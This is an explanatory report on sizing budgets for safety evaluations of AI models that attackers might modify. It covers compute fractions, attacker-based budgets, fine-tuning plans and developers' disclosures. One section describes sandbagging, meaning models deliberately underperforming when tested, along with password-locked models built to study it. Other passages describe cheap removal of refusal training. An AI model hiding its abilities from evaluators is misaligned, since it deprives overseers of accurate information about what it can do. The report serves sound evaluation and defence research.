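The evaluation budget could be set as a percentage of the compute used for the final training run alone, or of all the compute used to develop the model, including small trial versions, experiments and failed runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the total is between 1.2 and 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, a budget of 1% of all development compute equals 2.2% of the final run.

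The evidence for that range is thin. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. Smaller versions of BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, used about 63% of that project's compute. For GPT-3, the known share of compute outside the main run is only 14%, though Cottier and colleagues think the real share was almost certainly higher. All three models date from 2022 or earlier, so the ratio may differ for models that get much more post-training. The total also includes evaluation, so part of the testing budget would be counted in both the numerator and the denominator.

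The ambiguity gets worse if the developer measures cost in money. These are the same researchers' estimates for GPT-4:

| What counts as the cost of GPT-4 | Estimate | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware depreciation and energy, final run only | $40 million | $400,000 |
| Hardware depreciation over the whole development | $90 million | $900,000 |
| Purchase price of the hardware used for training | $800 million | $8 million |

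The purchase price is a poor basis, since the developer keeps the chips and uses them again. The first two rows are both reasonable, but one gives more than twice the budget of the other. Including staff would raise the figure further, since pay and equity for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of development costs in the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated them. A rule of "1% of training cost" that doesn't define the cost leaves the developer a lot of room to choose. The calculations below use the final training run, priced at what it would cost to rent the chips.

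### Where the 1% figure comes from

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a set of commitments on catastrophic risks, defined a level of danger called ASL-3 that would require stronger security and safeguards. A model belonged there if it could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. A model also qualified if it met either condition only after "additional post-training techniques corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". Those techniques included fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and better software around the model.

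The 1% in the ASL-3 definition limited how much an attacker was assumed to spend. Anthropic was worried about someone stealing a model and then fine-tuning it, and wanted the level to reflect the model's underlying knowledge. It also said that 1% of training cost would almost certainly be enough to remove refusal training, so refusal training was probably irrelevant to whether a model counted as ASL-3. The experiments on refusals support this, since some attacks cost less than a dollar.

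Under this definition, a developer can conclude that a model is below ASL-3 only if it believes that nobody could raise the model to ASL-3 for less than 1% of the model's training cost. The most direct way to find out is to spend about that much trying. Anthropic committed to testing with something close to its best methods of elicitation, meaning work to bring out the most a model can do, but it didn't commit to spending 1%.

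A year later, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the old rule differently, listing "using 1% of compute for elicitation" among the testing methods that the new version replaced. This description changed a limit on the attacker's costs into a compute budget for testers. Anyone who cites 1% as Anthropic's former testing budget is relying more on this summary than on the original definition.

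The 2024 version sets no percentage. Anthropic instead asks testers to show that they cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They have to use models without harmlessness training and, at a minimum, do basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses less. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. That is a fair reason to drop the percentage, but outsiders no longer have a figure to check the budget against.

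### How much a small budget can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) gives an early answer to whether 1% of training compute is a large or small budget. It reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model and found that the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. It is also the source of the earlier estimate that such improvements can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

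These figures come from existing benchmark results, and each applies to particular tasks. Two techniques that are each worth a factor of 5 don't necessarily give a factor of 25 together, because they may fix the same weakness. Still, the figures make it hard to dismiss the threat from an attacker with 1% of the developer's compute.

In 2024 Anthropic used an informal estimate that improvements after pre-training were worth a further factor of 3 each year. The estimate covers the whole field's progress, so it isn't directly comparable with the gain from one technique. It suggests that the same small budget yields more capability every year, as people publish better ways to use it.

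### When to test again

A developer may have to test a model again as the model, or the methods for improving it, get better. Anthropic tied the timing of these repeat tests to effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, the same amount of compute counts as twice as much effective compute.

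Under the 2023 policy, the company would test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where its tests would raise an alarm and the point where a model would become dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units, for example, the alarm is set at 10. A test at 9.9 units finds nothing. The next test, at 39.6, raises the alarm, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching 60.

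In 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because testing every three months had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. A developer with a fixed yearly budget faces the same choice between frequency and thoroughness, since halving the number of rounds doubles what it can spend on each.

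If better post-training methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year, they multiply it by about 1.7 in six months and by 4 in about 15 months. At that average rate, the six-month schedule would require a new test well before the fourfold compute trigger. But progress is uneven, and a single technique at the upper end of Davidson and colleagues' range would exceed both the fourfold trigger and the old sixfold buffer.

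These triggers work much better for closed models, whose developers can still act on a bad result. The first test of an open-weight model has to allow for years of improvement by other people. At the same assumed rate, a sixfold buffer would last about 20 months.

### Lines drawn for other purposes

Regulators have also set thresholds based on the compute used to modify a model. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models legal duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most advanced models, assessing severe risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify someone else's model and put the result on the market. The Commission presumes that such a company takes on a provider's duties for its modification if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

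If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It expects few modifiers to reach the cutoff for now, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

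The EU's one-third threshold is far higher than the 1% in Anthropic's old definition, but they serve different purposes. The EU rule determines who is legally responsible for a modified model. It doesn't set a testing budget, and someone who fine-tunes a model to build a weapon won't file the required documentation. The European Commission justifies the rule partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. This reasoning is more relevant to testing because it suggests that developers should foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, though the Commission does not say so.

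The guidelines also give the best argument for setting the budget as a fraction of training compute. Training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit in FLOP would allow less extra data for the large model. A fraction avoids this because, as with the attacks on filtered models, it depends only on the amounts of text. Someone with 30 billion tokens of useful data would use 3% of the original compute on a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and 0.2% on a model trained on 15 trillion. A fraction is therefore a sensible way to describe an attacker who is short of data, though a dollar figure is better for one who is short of money.

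California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed compute limit. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues note in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that the bill treated versions of a model fine-tuned within this limit as "covered model derivatives", subject to the same rules as the original. The final text set the limit at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6% of the training compute for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill came closer than the EU rule to making developers answer for what others do with their models, but it also set no minimum budget for making and testing derivatives.

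### Two models at $2 an hour

Suppose that renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and that it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. A very large model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then have a 1% budget of:

5 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours, or about $7 million

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, so we don't need to assume a speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, and 1% would be 21,000 hours, or $42,000. An attacker with $1 million could rent 500,000 hours, or 24% of what the original training took.

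| Model | Training cost | 1% of it | $1 million as a share | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | $4.2 million | $42,000 | 24% | 238% |
| A model costing $100 million | $100 million | $1 million | 1% | 10% |
| A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $694 million | $6.9 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |

A 1% budget matches or exceeds the attacker's $1 million only when training costs at least $100 million. For gpt-oss, 1% is $42,000, so the attacker would outspend the developer by a factor of 24. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a large compute budget, and $42,000 is probably too small to count as large.

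The result doesn't depend much on the rental price. If the developer pays $2 an hour and the attacker pays $4.50, $1 million still buys the attacker about 11% of the compute that trained gpt-oss-120b.

A group that can spend 24%, or even 238%, of the model's training cost on an attack may still lack the data and staff to train a good model from scratch. For such a group, the published weights are worth much more than the $4.2 million bill for renting the chips to train them. The developer therefore has reason to consider these attackers, although the case is weaker for the largest budgets, where the release saves the attacker less.

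A testing budget set as a fixed percentage of training compute also shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic used an estimate that each year's algorithmic improvements were equivalent to about 2.8 times more compute. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $36 million next year and $13 million the year after. A 1% testing budget would fall from $1 million to $360,000 and then to $130,000, although attackers would have as much money as before. Setting the budget as a percentage of effective compute would avoid this, but developers measure effective compute in different ways and outsiders can hardly check it.

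The main weakness of setting the budget as a fraction of training compute is that it gives the smallest budgets to small, efficient models, which are also the cheapest for other people to run and retrain. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, 1% is probably enough to match what most criminal groups could spend, although a state could spend more.

### A budget based on the attacker

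The alternative is to base the budget on the attacker's resources, regardless of what the model cost to train. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, did this for hacking. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100 GPU, which cost less than $36, and asked how much the attacker could improve an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model. The attacker had no access to a stronger model or outside expertise.

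The agent was tested on 36 held-back puzzles from InterCode CTF, a collection from a hacking competition for high-school students. Without improvements, it solved 58% of them, or 21 puzzles, in one attempt. Within the budget, the best strategy raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about 29 puzzles.

Wei and colleagues compared five strategies available to an attacker: letting the agent try a puzzle many times, giving it more steps per attempt, having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign the procedure it follows. Rewriting the instructions did best. Training and redesign also helped, but they used much more compute before the attack began. An evaluation budgeted only for fine-tuning would therefore have missed the gains that required the least compute in this study.

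Part of the improvement comes from extra attempts, since the baseline allowed only one and the improved agent could make several. As with gpt-oss, repeated attempts are more realistic for someone searching a copied program for flaws than for an intruder on a live network. Wei and colleagues measured the two situations separately and found much larger gains when the attacker could start over.

The puzzles were easy and the sample was small. The researchers chose eight hours to show how little compute is enough, not because they thought real attackers would stop there. The study therefore can't be used to set a developer's budget, but it shows that a tester who runs the standard agent only once can miss a large gain that costs little.

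Sizing the budget by the attacker's resources helps the developer learn what that attacker could do with the model. The budget also stays the same when training gets cheaper. The difficulty is choosing the attacker. In hacking, there may be no natural limit on the attacker's budget, because a successful attack can pay for more compute. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings in over a billion dollars a year. In biology, the attacker may have little money or may be backed by a state, and published estimates of these budgets are scarce.

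Evaluators also struggle to match the time attackers have. Anthropic's 2024 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, but Anthropic wanted its own testing and the resulting decision to take about a month. More chips can make up for some of the missing time, but they can't replace up to eleven more months of trial and error.

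A small developer may also find such a budget hard to afford. OpenAI could easily have spent $1 million testing gpt-oss-120b, but this would be very hard for a start-up that had struggled to raise $4.2 million for training. Anthropic's 2024 wording partly solves this problem, since testers need only enough resources to *extrapolate* to a realistic attacker. They could test at $10,000, $40,000 and $160,000, then use the trend in scores to estimate the result at $1 million. This is cheaper but riskier, because a model's score may jump once it can do every step of a task.

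The 2023 policy also used the price of human labour as a reference point. Anthropic capped the cost of running the model at roughly $1,000 for each attempt at a test task, about what it would pay an expert for eight hours. It listed five example tasks and allowed ten attempts at each, so one full round could cost up to $50,000. Even without the cost of fine-tuning, that is more than 1% of the training cost of gpt-oss-120b. In practice the total would be lower, since testers could stop attempts that were making no progress.

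### Spending until the scores stop rising

A developer could also keep adding compute until the score stops improving, rather than set the budget in advance. Wei and colleagues recommend this for the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt, and say that testers should show that the score has levelled off. Many published evaluations report results for only one setting, so readers can't tell whether twice the compute would have changed them.

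It is harder than it sounds to say when a score has stopped rising. The share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts often follows a curve that climbs quickly and then flattens. An invented example is:

score = e^(−1/√k)

| Attempts per task | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | |
| 4 | 61% | 24 points |
| 16 | 78% | 17 points |
| 64 | 88% | 10 points |
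| 256 | 94% | 6 points |

Each row uses four times as much compute as the one above and raises the score by less. The score never fully levels off, so the developer needs a stopping rule, such as ending the test when four times the compute adds less than 5 points. Under that rule, this test would need 1,024 attempts per task. On a test with about 100 questions, though, 5 or 6 points is close to the margin of error, so a tester might mistake noise for a plateau. As with limits on dangerous capability, the developer should set the rule before seeing any scores.

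A real plateau may also be caused by the method rather than the model. When Wei and colleagues allowed their agent more steps, it often got stuck repeating the same command, and the extra steps achieved nothing. Someone looking only at the scores could have concluded that the model had reached its limit, when the software around it needed repair. Anthropic planned for this in 2023 by having a person read the records of failed attempts and adjust the software or the training if the model kept giving up or going in circles. Even after such repairs, a flat curve for one strategy is weak evidence about the others. In the Princeton study, having the agent rewrite its instructions worked better than having it try again, so stopping when repeated attempts plateaued would have been a mistake.

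This approach saves money on weak models. If a small model's score is flat and far below the developer's limit after $20,000 of varied attempts, spending another $980,000 would probably change the result very little. With a strong model, the cost could be open-ended, so the developer needs another reason to stop.

A developer can base its testing budget on what a realistic attacker could spend. It could start with cheap tests, as Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed, and continue up to that amount only while the scores are rising or close to the limit. If they are still rising when the budget runs out, the model could score higher with more work, so the developer has to leave a wider margin or keep the weights private. The percentage of training compute then matters mainly for planning, because a developer that works out its likely testing bill before training begins will know whether it can afford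 to release the model openly.

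## What the evaluation budget must pay for

A developer learns little from spending even a generous budget on a single fine-tuning run. If the run fails to make the model more dangerous, the model may have been unable to learn, but the cause may also have been wrong settings, poor training material, an unlucky random seed or the lack of a tool the model needed. An outsider can keep trying until something works, so the developer has to rule out these other explanations before concluding much from a failed run. This takes up most of the budget.

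### Fine-tuning runs

Removing refusals is cheap. In the experiments described earlier, it cost between less than a dollar and about $500. Evaluators can then use one copy of the model without refusals as the starting point for every risk area.

Training a model to be more capable costs more because the developer has to do it separately for each area. OpenAI trained one copy of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking. Training a single copy on both would save money, but an attacker who cares only about biology wouldn't make that compromise.

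Each area also needs pilot runs, which are short trials to find a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), a training length and other settings that work. If a developer picks settings at random, the chance that at least one of n pilots lands in the best tenth of all settings is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If pilot runs use randomly chosen fine-tuning settings, the chance that at least one setting is among the best 10% is 65% for 10 pilots, 88% for 20 and over 98% for 40. Short pilots can also mislead, since some safeguards hold at first and fail later. Running the best two or three settings for longer is safer than relying on the top result from the short pilots.

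The full run needs repeating too. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point spread between runs that differed only in random seed. A developer with only one result can't tell whether it falls near the top or bottom of such a spread.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a developer has three risk areas. In each, it does ten pilots at a tenth of full size, then one full run:

3 × (10 × 0.1 + 1) = 6 full runs' worth of compute

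If the whole evaluation budget is 1% of training compute and a third of it goes on running the models, about 0.67% is left for fine-tuning. Each full run gets a sixth of that, or about 0.11% of training compute. The table shows what happens when the developer adds repeats and more pilots, with chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b and costs at $2 per chip-hour.

| Plan in each of three areas | Total, in full runs | One full run, as a share of training compute | One full run for gpt-oss-120b |
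|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pilots, 1 full run | 6 | 0.11% | 2,333 hours ($4,700) |
| 10 pilots, 3 full runs | 12 | 0.056% | 1,167 hours ($2,300) |
| 40 pilots, 3 full runs | 21 | 0.032% | 667 hours ($1,300) |

Whether these runs are too small depends on the model. For one trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.11% covers supervised fine-tuning on about 17 billion tokens. That is probably far more than anyone could collect on a narrow dangerous subject, so the developer would run out of good text before compute. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, the plan in the last row allows only about 175 million tokens per run. The longest attack in that study used 305 million, so a developer with a 1% budget who did enough pilots and repeats wouldn't have enough compute to copy it.

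The allocation also shows that a budget based on what an attacker could spend has to apply to each risk area separately. An attacker with $1 million who only wants to break into computers can spend all of it on hacking, while a developer with the same amount has to divide it among three risk areas.

### Tools, experts and data

An attacker can add some capabilities to a model without fine-tuning it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning a model to bring out its abilities doesn't show what it would gain from tools, from better software around it (scaffolding), or from a training run large enough to teach it something new. Giving gpt-oss a browser raised its tacit-knowledge score by 8.4 points, while the extra biology training added 0.3. Building and debugging tools and scaffolding takes little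 compute but a lot of engineers' time.

Expert time can cost more than compute. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest in *Safety Cases* (2024) that testers do the dangerous-capability tasks themselves and then train the model on records of how they did them. At the earlier figure of about $1,000 per expert per day, 100 day-long demonstrations would cost $100,000, more than twice the entire 1% compute budget for gpt-oss-120b. A budget stated in FLOP leaves out this cost, as well as the expert time needed to write test questions, check the grading and read failed attempts.

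### Compute at the time of use

A model usually does better when it works on a problem for longer or tries it more often, so testers who set a low token limit can make a capable model look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than usual on five tests. The researchers, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, let the models submit up to 999 answers. When a model filled its context window, software replaced the earlier text with a summary so that the model could continue. The researchers also reused data from two hacking tests, which covered an overlapping set of ten models.

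| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one or two of six |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
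| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about half |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Capture-the-flag hacking puzzles | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The last column also uses a low threshold, counting a model as still improving if its score is rising by at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the final doubling. On the hacking puzzles, each model made 355 attempts, so two late successes would be enough to meet that threshold. All ten models met it, which makes the result more convincing but doesn't show that they were improving quickly.

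The results also suggest that a fixed budget understates the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Newer models in the study did better mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more consistently, and hard problems tend to need long attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. If, for example, an old model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, and a new one scores 45% and 65%, the measured advance grows from 5 points to 23 with the larger budget. A developer that compares its new model with an older open model at a low budget could therefore badly underestimate the marginal risk.

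How testers count success matters nearly as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks, so the setup with feedback is a reasonable model of hacking but probably too generous for biology. Even the setup without feedback is generous, because it gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. An attacker who can't recognise the right answer benefits less from repeated attempts, and when McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most tests.

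A tester can also split the same total between several shorter attempts. Using ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with the split. These scores again count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, whereas majority voting also has to select the right answer, and it didn't help gpt-oss with tacit knowledge.

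None of the seven tests measures knowledge of biological weapons. Results on questions that depend on recalling a fact may be more like those on HealthBench, where longer attempts hardly helped, but that is a guess.

To see what a third of a 1% budget buys, recall that running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, against 6 for training:

(2 × tokens run) / (6 × tokens trained on) = 0.33%

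The evaluation budget lets the developer run about 1% as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 150 billion. Giving one version of that model five attempts at each of the 71 hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 18 billion. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, the budget would allow 5.5 billion, less than a third of that maximum. The test could take less compute than these figures suggest, because successful attempts stop early, or more, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

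### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also score badly because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this, or a sufficiently advanced model might do it on its own if it detected that it was being tested. Fine-tuning might reveal the hidden ability even if better prompts never do.

Few natural examples of models with hidden abilities are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code.

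On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even those locked with different passwords, so testers don't need examples of every dangerous task. But it also means that someone who fine-tunes an open model for a harmless purpose could unlock an ability its developer never saw.

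Fine-tuning worked less well under several conditions:

- When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the locked model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below its real ability, however many examples it saw.
- When the model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well, as with finding mistakes in code, it never reached the level it showed with the password.
- When the researchers used only reinforcement learning, the model had to produce some good answers by chance before training could reward them. A model imitating a very weak mathematician produced too few.
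- When the training problems came from a subject outside the locked ones, the locked abilities mostly stayed hidden.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier, weaker Claude, which limits what anyone can conclude from the result. Weak teachers will become a bigger problem as models overtake the people who write the demonstrations.

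Clymer and colleagues likewise consider training on demonstrations the best available method for showing that a model can't do something, and a failure of reinforcement learning weaker evidence. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss's biology training. Gpt-oss could already answer many of the questions, so it had more to build on than the weak mathematician did. Even so, its small gains are weaker evidence of a limit on its abilities than they would be if training on expert demonstrations had also failed.

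The password experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers deliberately trained the hidden skill into the models, so it may have been unusually easy to bring out. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide their ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a harder test case, which adds circuit breaking to a password-locked model so that its internal signals change along with its answers when the password is missing. Casper and colleagues cite the password study and later work by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that modifying a model can bring out abilities it doesn't otherwise show. A failure to find such abilities is much harder to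 interpret than a success.

### Other kinds of tampering

The budget also has to cover tests of the other ways to change a model: editing weights directly, deleting weights (pruning), combining it with other models (merging), storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization) and training a new model on the old one's answers (distillation). Casper and colleagues say nobody has yet studied several of these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Quantization is worth testing even if no attacker is involved, because a compressed copy may be the only one that fits on an ordinary user's computer.

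Testing every combination of fine-tuning settings is not feasible. Five learning rates, five training lengths, four datasets and three algorithms make 300 combinations, or 900 runs across three risk areas. If each run uses 0.11% of the compute used to train the model, fine-tuning alone would take about as much compute as the original training.

Developers would like to skip redundant tests, but Casper and colleagues say there is no general understanding of which attacks a tester needs. A test is redundant if another test always finds at least as much danger. The evidence so far suggests that few pairs of tests meet that standard. On most models, but not all, fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt attacks described earlier, and on Llama-3.1-8B, direct weight editing found more danger than fine-tuning did.

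*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that researchers record how informative and how burdensome each evaluation is compared with others, so that regulators can tell when a cheaper one would be equally effective. Such records would help, but a test that was redundant on last year's models may not be redundant on this year's. Pruning, merging and quantization need little or no training, so most of the cost is in testing the altered copies. A developer can save money by giving every copy a short test first and running the long one, with tools and a large token budget, only on those that score highest.

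### Matching tests to attackers

How far down the list to go depends on who might use the model. Tse and colleagues describe four types of actor, and the last column of the table suggests what a developer could test for each.

| Actor | What they can do | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tricks | Known jailbreaks on the released model, and a stripped copy with a small token budget |
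| Skilled developers | Use public fine-tuning and editing tools on a single machine | Refusal removal, weight editing and short fine-tuning runs |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents and other software around it | Capability training in each risk area, with tools and a large token budget |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on private data, expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's | The largest runs the developer can afford, then an estimate of what more would add |

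The stripped copy is in the first row because ordinary users can download one that somebody else has made, though they may lack the hardware to run it for long. The low end of the curves in the 2026 study shows what a person with little computing power could get from a model, and the high end shows what a rich organisation could get, so one set of runs can cover both.

Tse and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability limits may need to be lower for open-weight models, because an open release reaches all four groups at once. The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss falls between the last two groups. No test can fully reproduce an attacker in the last group, who by definition has resources like the developer's and can keep working long after the release.

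### A margin for methods nobody has invented yet

Some future improvements will come from techniques that don't exist when the developer runs its tests. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, which made existing models noticeably more capable without changing their weights. They argue that testers will probably never find the best software for a given task, so a developer must either show a margin of safety or watch for new methods and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so their only option is to show a margin of safety.

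Measuring the margin on a scale helps because two models can both fail to carry out a whole cyberattack, even if one got stuck at the beginning and the other at the last step. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions and separate parts of a dangerous task to see how far away a model is. Partial scores would have made OpenAI's cyber ranges more informative, since neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of them unaided. The Last Ones, the network attack in the inference study, gives credit for each of 32 steps.

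One way to estimate how wide the margin should be is to retest old open models with current methods. Suppose a model scored 30 when it came out two years ago, and the best current tools and training methods raise the same weights to 42, a gain of 12 points. If a developer's new model scores 50 after fine-tuning and its limit is 60, the 10-point margin might not last two years. The estimate is rough, because progress is uneven and a gain on one model may not carry over to another, but it is better than choosing a number that feels safe.

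Margins will also get harder to show. Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as strong for today's weaker systems but expect it to fail for very capable ones, because an AI system able to do half of all office work would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Once the weights are released, a new test is useful only for warning people and informing the decision on the next model.

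### What a null result has to disclose

"We fine-tuned the model for harm and found no dangerous capability" could describe a year of expert work or an afternoon. To judge it, a reader needs to know:

- how much compute went into each run, how many settings the developer tried and how it chose among them;
- who made the training material, how much there was and whether its quality was above the model's own level;
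- how much the results varied between repeated runs, with the worst one as well as the average;
- how the score changed with the token budget, whether it was still rising at the limit, and whether the model could learn that an answer was wrong;
- which tools and software the model had, and how often it failed because of them;
- which kinds of tampering the developer left out.

The report should also state the smallest gain the test could have detected. On ProtocolQA, the extra biology training raised gpt-oss's score from 25.6% to 28.2%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 12 points either way, so the true gain could have been almost 15 points. Using the same questions both times and averaging over several attempts reduces the uncertainty, but a reader can't tell by how much without the underlying figures.

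The most useful addition would be a test of whether the method can succeed. A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample also tests a sample that contains lead, to check that the equipment works. Evaluators could run a similar check with a password-locked model. One team would lock a harmless skill behind a password in a copy of the model, then give the copy to the evaluators without the password. If the evaluators can't recover the skill, their failure to find a dangerous one in the real model is very weak evidence that it isn't there. Recovering the skill wouldn't show that they can teach the model new ones. That needs a separate check, such as training the model in a harmless subject it knows poorly.

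Some of these details would help an attacker, particularly the training material and the settings that worked best. The developer can share these with an outside reviewer in confidence, as OpenAI did with METR, and publish the rest. The amount of compute, the number of runs and the spread of the scores would help an attacker very little.

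## Which developers test stripped versions, and what rules ask of them

By late 2025, most of the leading open-weight developers had published no tests of modified versions, so readers didn't have even a null result to judge. Developers of closed models have published more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used non-refusing versions of their closed models in tests, but neither went as far with them as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

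### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. They also surveyed what developers disclose about safeguards. For each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, they read the technical report or model card for its most popular model of 2025.

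The table shows three of the five safeguards they looked for. The last row adds GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August 2026. That row is based on the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, and public accounts of the release.

| Model | Developer | Safety filtering of training data | Tests of tampered copies | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
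| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | Separate paper | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | A full section | No mention | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention | No mention |
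| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Z.AI | No mention in the model card | No mention in the model card | Two weeks of access for vetted partners |

None of the ten original reports mentions the other two safeguards, which were training a model to resist tampering and finding ways to trace modified copies. The filtering column also overstates what some developers did, because their reports describe cleaning the data used for later safety training rather than keeping hazardous material out of pre-training.

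A developer may have run a test that its report doesn't mention. Casper and colleagues offer three explanations: developers don't use these methods, they use them without writing about it, or the methods aren't good enough yet. The third may explain why nobody reports tamper-resistant training. It is a weak reason for leaving out tampering tests, since removing a model's refusals takes few resources and researchers have known how to do it since 2023.

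The omission also matters more for some models than others. LLaDA-8B has only 8 billion parameters, so a copy trained for harm would probably not have been very dangerous. But DeepSeek-R1 was strong enough that OpenAI used a later version of it as a main comparison for gpt-oss.

Casper and colleagues also looked at six image and video generators, chosen because people commonly use them to make deepfakes. The FLUX and Wan2.x reports include a few sentences on filtering training data for safety. None of the six reports mentions a tampering test, although people already misuse these models.

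Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to do this work. Some large open-weight developers even put legal or technical obstacles in the way of others' good-faith safety testing.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

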